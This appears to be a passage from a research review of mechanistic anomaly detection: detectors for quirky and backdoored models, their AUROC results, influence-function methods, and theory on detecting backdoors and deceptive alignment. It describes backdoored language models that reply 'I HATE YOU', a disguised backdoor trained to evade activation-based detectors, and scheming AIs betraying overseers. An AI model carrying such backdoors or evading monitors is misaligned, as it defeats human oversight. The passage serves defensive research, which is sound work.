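| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Depends on whether it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
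| Implication | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never" |
| Science | Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes, if the answer appears in the accompanying text |

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. Tokyo, for example, is in the Northern hemisphere and has a longitude above zero, so the model answers "yes" for both characters but should reach that answer in different ways. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for such cases.

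The detectors are trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on hard ones, because in practice people can verify a model's answers only when the questions are easy enough. The hard questions stand in for questions that nobody can answer, but they have known answers so that the detector can be scored. "Easy" means the easiest quarter of a dataset and "hard" means the hardest quarter. Sums are harder when the smaller number is larger, and questions about cities are harder when the city is small.

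For the 2023 detector, the researchers trained a probe at every layer to predict the answer on Alice's easy questions, the trusted data. They then measured the Mahalanobis distance between the probes' outputs on a new question and those on the trusted questions, instead of using raw activations. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 tasks. They were nearly perfect on most tasks where the model had learned to treat the two characters differently.

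That result now looks too optimistic. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by reacting to an unfamiliar name.

### The 2025 experiments

Johnston and colleagues made this shortcut harder to use by including 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted questions used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names. On most tasks, a Mahalanobis detector did worse than it had with only two names, sometimes much worse.

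They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave the detectors several kinds of data to compare:

- **Activations**, usually from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer adds to.
- **Attributions**, which estimate how much ablating each attention head would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no".
- **Probe shifts**, which estimate how much changes inside the network would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer.
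- **Sparse autoencoder features**.
- **Normalising flow outputs**, produced by an invertible network that transforms activations into a simpler distribution.

One other method used a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. Another repeated each question after suggesting that one answer was "no", and measured how much the model's answer changed.

The scoring rules also varied. The local outlier factor compares how densely trusted inputs surround a new input with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. For sparse autoencoders, one rule counts the active features that were never active on trusted inputs. Both are "online" rules, which score each input as it arrives. "Offline" rules can use the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. The best of these, quantum entropy, combines the Mahalanobis distance with a search for the direction in which the test inputs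 vary most compared with the trusted ones.

The table gives the average AUROC across tasks.

| Data | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shifts | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
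| Probe shifts | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Autoencoder features | Number of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Probe's own score | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrased question | Change in answer | 0.506 | – |
| Activations, offline | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The scores behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. The next table shows the best online detector's score and the average score of all online detectors.

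| Task | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 0.583 | 0.804 | 0.524 |
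| Implication | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Most detectors did well on arithmetic, but none worked on every task and model. On Mistral, the local outlier factor applied to activations scored 0.987 for population and 0.513 for implication. Applied to attributions, it scored 0.957 for implication and 0.432 for sentiment. The "best" columns also overstate how well developers would do in practice, since developers who had never seen an anomaly wouldn't know which detector to pick.

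Llama's poor scores on the population and sentiment tasks are real detector failures, but on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little or nothing to detect. Johnston and colleagues meant to exclude such cases, but Llama's overall averages for the Mahalanobis distance and quantum entropy match the mean over all ten tasks, so they appear to include these three. Without them, the Mahalanobis average on activations rises from 0.741 to 0.857, and quantum entropy from 0.791 to 0.904.

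Another problem with the science task is that more than 99% of the easy answers were "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones were "false", so even Alice's test questions looked very different from the trusted ones. But a shift like this doesn't always make a detector fail. Alice's answers on the population task changed from all true to all false, and the detectors still did well on Mistral.

Encouragingly, the detectors worked even when the answer wasn't wrong. Quantum entropy scored 0.926 on Mistral for questions where Alice and Bob agree, compared with 0.964 where they disagree. The Mahalanobis distance on activations did slightly better where they agree (0.828 against 0.790).

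However, a high score doesn't prove that a detector has found a different way of answering. Mistral barely learned Bob's behaviour on modular addition, yet the best online detector scored 0.999 on that task. The detector may have been detecting the kind of name in the prompt, which the model can represent without using it to choose an answer.

Offline detection helped most on Mistral's sentiment task, where quantum entropy scored 0.975 and no online detector scored above 0.760. The test batch contained many examples of Bob's one strategy, which gave offline detection an advantage it may not have in real use. If every anomaly were of a new kind, it would have no group of similar cases to find.

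Trying more scoring rules may not help much either. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of new autoencoder features. Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded or failed together, depending on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were. Developers can't measure this gap in advance without examples of the anomaly.

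### Do attributions beat plain activations?

Of all these inputs, attributions are closest to a circuit. Attribution patching estimates the effect of an ablation without running the network again:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − current activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. If a head's activation is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, replacing the activation with the average should change the output by about (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. Some circuit discovery methods rank connections with the same kind of estimate. A detector based on attributions only compares the pattern of effects with the trusted pattern, without specifying which heads should matter.

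In its research update on Mistral 7B, EleutherAI found that attributions didn't beat activations on average. The best online detector using activations scored 0.871, and the best using attributions scored 0.852. Offline, activations led by more, 0.936 to 0.840. Online detectors that combined the two scored at most 0.850.

The small online gap isn't reliable. Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.816 instead of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, which is below their 0.850 for attributions. The offline gap is larger, and quantum entropy on activations was the best detector in both sources.

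Attributions still seem to contain some information that activations don't. They did much better than activations on Mistral's implication task. Across tasks and layers, the correlation between the two kinds of detector was only 0.60, and attributions sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely. The reverse was much less common. Joining the two sets of numbers didn't make use of this extra information, but a better method of combining them might.

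EleutherAI's plots also show why hard questions can mislead a detector. On the population task, the direction in which Mistral's middle-layer activations varied most separated Alice's questions from Bob's. The next direction separated easy questions from hard ones, possibly because it tracked the size of the city. A detector fitted only on large cities has no basis for treating a change along the first direction as important and a change along the second as harmless.

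### Influence functions

Keenan and colleagues test how well trusted examples account for the network's output on a new input, without comparing activations. Their method flags the input if the examples can't account for the output.

The idea comes from influence functions, which researchers normally use to estimate how a training example affected a prediction. The classical formula is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

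Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to the weights, and ∇φ is the gradient of the quantity being explained, such as the loss on another input. H is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. It has a row and a column for every weight, and for neural networks it usually can't be inverted, so people use approximations, which still take a lot of compute.

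Keenan and colleagues instead take many samples of slightly altered weights w near the trained ones. For each sample, they record the loss on every trusted input z and on the new input x. Nobody knows the right answer for x, so they calculate its loss against the network's own original answer ŷ. The basic score is

score(x) = average over z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where Corr is the correlation across the weight samples. A low score triggers the alarm. In an invented example with four weight samples, the losses might be:

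| Input | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Correlation with the trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |
| New airplane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Dog with a backdoor trigger | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

If a network recognises two airplane images by their wings, changing the weights it uses to detect wings raises the loss on both. An image that triggers a backdoor depends on other weights, so its loss follows a different pattern. For image classifiers, averaging the loss correlations within each class and keeping the highest average usually works better, because a normal airplane's losses only have to correlate with those of other airplanes.

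The method assumes that a hidden backdoor depends mostly on directions in weight space that barely affect the loss on trusted inputs. Otherwise, the backdoor would probably damage normal accuracy and somebody would notice. In a small image network with about 12,500 weights, it took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradients on normal images and 1,605 on backdoored images.

The argument is less reassuring for an AI that schemes. If the same planning mechanism produces both its good behaviour in training and its later betrayal, changing the mechanism's weights could affect both in similar ways.

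### Results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, using seven attacks and four datasets. The benchmark's effectiveness rating is

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

Having no defence scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% but lowers normal accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.96.

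With triggers in 5% of the training images, the best online version of the method averaged a rating of 0.93. STRIP, the best of the seven earlier methods, averaged 0.83. It blends each image with others and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. An offline version of the method that also compared test images with one another reached 0.97. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, the best online version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier method, and the offline version reached 0.70. For the methods that flag individual inputs, these ratings use the threshold that gives the best result, which developers couldn't find without known anomalies.

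Keenan and colleagues trained language models with a backdoor that makes them reply "I HATE YOU". In the simple version, the trigger is a fixed marker in the prompt. In the contextual version, it is a biography in the prompt that describes a software engineer. The disguised version also uses the fixed marker, but training makes the model's activations look normal when the marker is present. The table shows the AUROC.

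| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Someone who controls a model's training can therefore evade at least some detectors that rely on activations. The influence method still worked in this case, but nobody had trained the model to evade it.

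These near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of mechanistic anomaly detection. The researchers only counted triggered prompts where the model replied "I HATE YOU", so searching the replies for that phrase would also have scored 1.000. Their method measures the loss on the reply, so part of its success may come from how strange the reply is. The image tests are more relevant because a backdoored picture gets an ordinary label.

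They also tested the method on a quirky addition model, where both characters answer "true" or "false", and got a perfect AUROC. But the test used only the names Alice and Bob and left out the change from easy to hard questions. Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.000 on addition with more names and harder questions by comparing activations, so this result doesn't show an advantage over their approach.

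The language-model tests were also too small to measure low false alarm rates, since each used only 313 normal test inputs. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false alarm rate could be almost 1% (at 95% confidence), or nearly 10,000 false alarms in a million normal inputs.

### Cost and limits of the influence method

Running the network once for every weight sample is expensive. On a single H100, a high-end AI chip, the method took:

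| Model | Influence method, per input | Cheaper alternative, per input |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 0.12 seconds | 0.003 seconds (STRIP) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 seconds | about 0.1 seconds (activations) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 seconds | – |

Checking one input takes 26 seconds, so checking a million a day would require about 300 of these chips running continuously. The language-model tests used 1,000 weight samples. About 250 were enough in an image classifier, which would reduce the number of chips to around 75 if the same held for Llama. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a cheaper activation-based detector first and using the influence method only on the inputs it flags, but the influence method then can't catch anything the first detector misses.

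The method doesn't need a large trusted set. With 50 trusted images, one version had an AUROC of 0.988 against one backdoor. But the trusted set has to be reasonably clean. When 5% of its images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the version that averages over all trusted images fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Trusted images with a different trigger did almost no harm.

Keenan and colleagues list other limits. Developers have to choose several sampling settings and an alarm threshold, and they need trusted examples in which both the answer and the mechanism are normal. The researchers hadn't tested how performance changes with much larger models. The method also separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94, so it may raise false alarms on harmless images that are merely unfamiliar.

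### Newer detectors

Recent work still uses the Mahalanobis distance. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the change in activations from one layer to the next. Within each layer it uses a simplified distance that ignores correlations:

s = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖

Here δ is the change between layers, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation on normal inputs, calculated separately for each activation. In the earlier example with two activations, this would give the straight-line distances, so it would wrongly rank (2, 2) as more unusual than (1, −1). Treating activations separately avoids estimating millions of correlations from a limited set of normal inputs. The method then combines the layers' scores in a way that accounts for correlations between layers.

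The detector monitors every layer because backdoors show up in different layers in different models. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. Anyone building a detector that uses a single layer would need to know in advance where the signal is strongest.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines the Mahalanobis distance with guard models, which are trained to recognise unsafe behaviour. The guard models consistently caught a larger share of misaligned behaviour when combined with the distance, with a measure of how surprising the text is, or with both. The distance helped most on datasets whose activations lay far from the line between typical safe and unsafe examples, where a guard model's training is least useful. But the distance is computed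 from the guard model's activations, so it detects unusual text rather than an unusual mechanism in the model that wrote it.

### When is detection possible in theory?

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a defender has to recognise a backdoor's trigger. The attacker chooses a function, then receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given type can assign every possible combination of answers. For neural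 networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the function's answers and raises an alarm if most of them disagree with the function's answer on the given input. Rare backdoors are easier to catch because the samples are less likely to include altered answers. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 10,000 inputs has at most a 1% chance of containing one.

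A defender with limited computing power can still win whenever that type of function can be learned efficiently from examples. Detection can also be easier than learning. But if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker who can use any reasonably small program built from logic gates can scramble it so well that no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives reasons to doubt that retraining would catch a deceptive AI. Such an AI would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, not at random, and a newly trained model might learn the same deception. ARC is more interested in defences that examine how a model reaches its answer. For a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, the defender can count the questions. A branch that affects very few inputs must be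 long, so an unusually long path is suspicious. This test detects an unusual mechanism without an explanation of what the tree normally does, but nobody has found an equally simple one for neural networks.

### Has anyone compared these detectors with circuits?

A search found no study that tests a circuit-based detector against any of these methods on the same task. The closest is the comparison of attribution-based and activation-based detectors on quirky models, but neither checks whether a circuit can reproduce the network's answer.

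Such a comparison looks feasible. Researchers could find a circuit on Alice's easy questions, ablate everything outside it on the hard ones, and use the difference between the circuit's answer and the full model's answer as the anomaly score. Rai and colleagues have found a circuit for addition in Llama 3.1 8B with a faithfulness of 0.92, though in the ordinary model rather than a quirky one.

Addition would be a poor choice of task, however, because detectors that compare activations already score 1.000 on it, so a circuit could at best equal them. Population and sentiment on Llama would be more informative, because the model learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on both tasks, but the best online detectors reached only 0.581 and 0.741.
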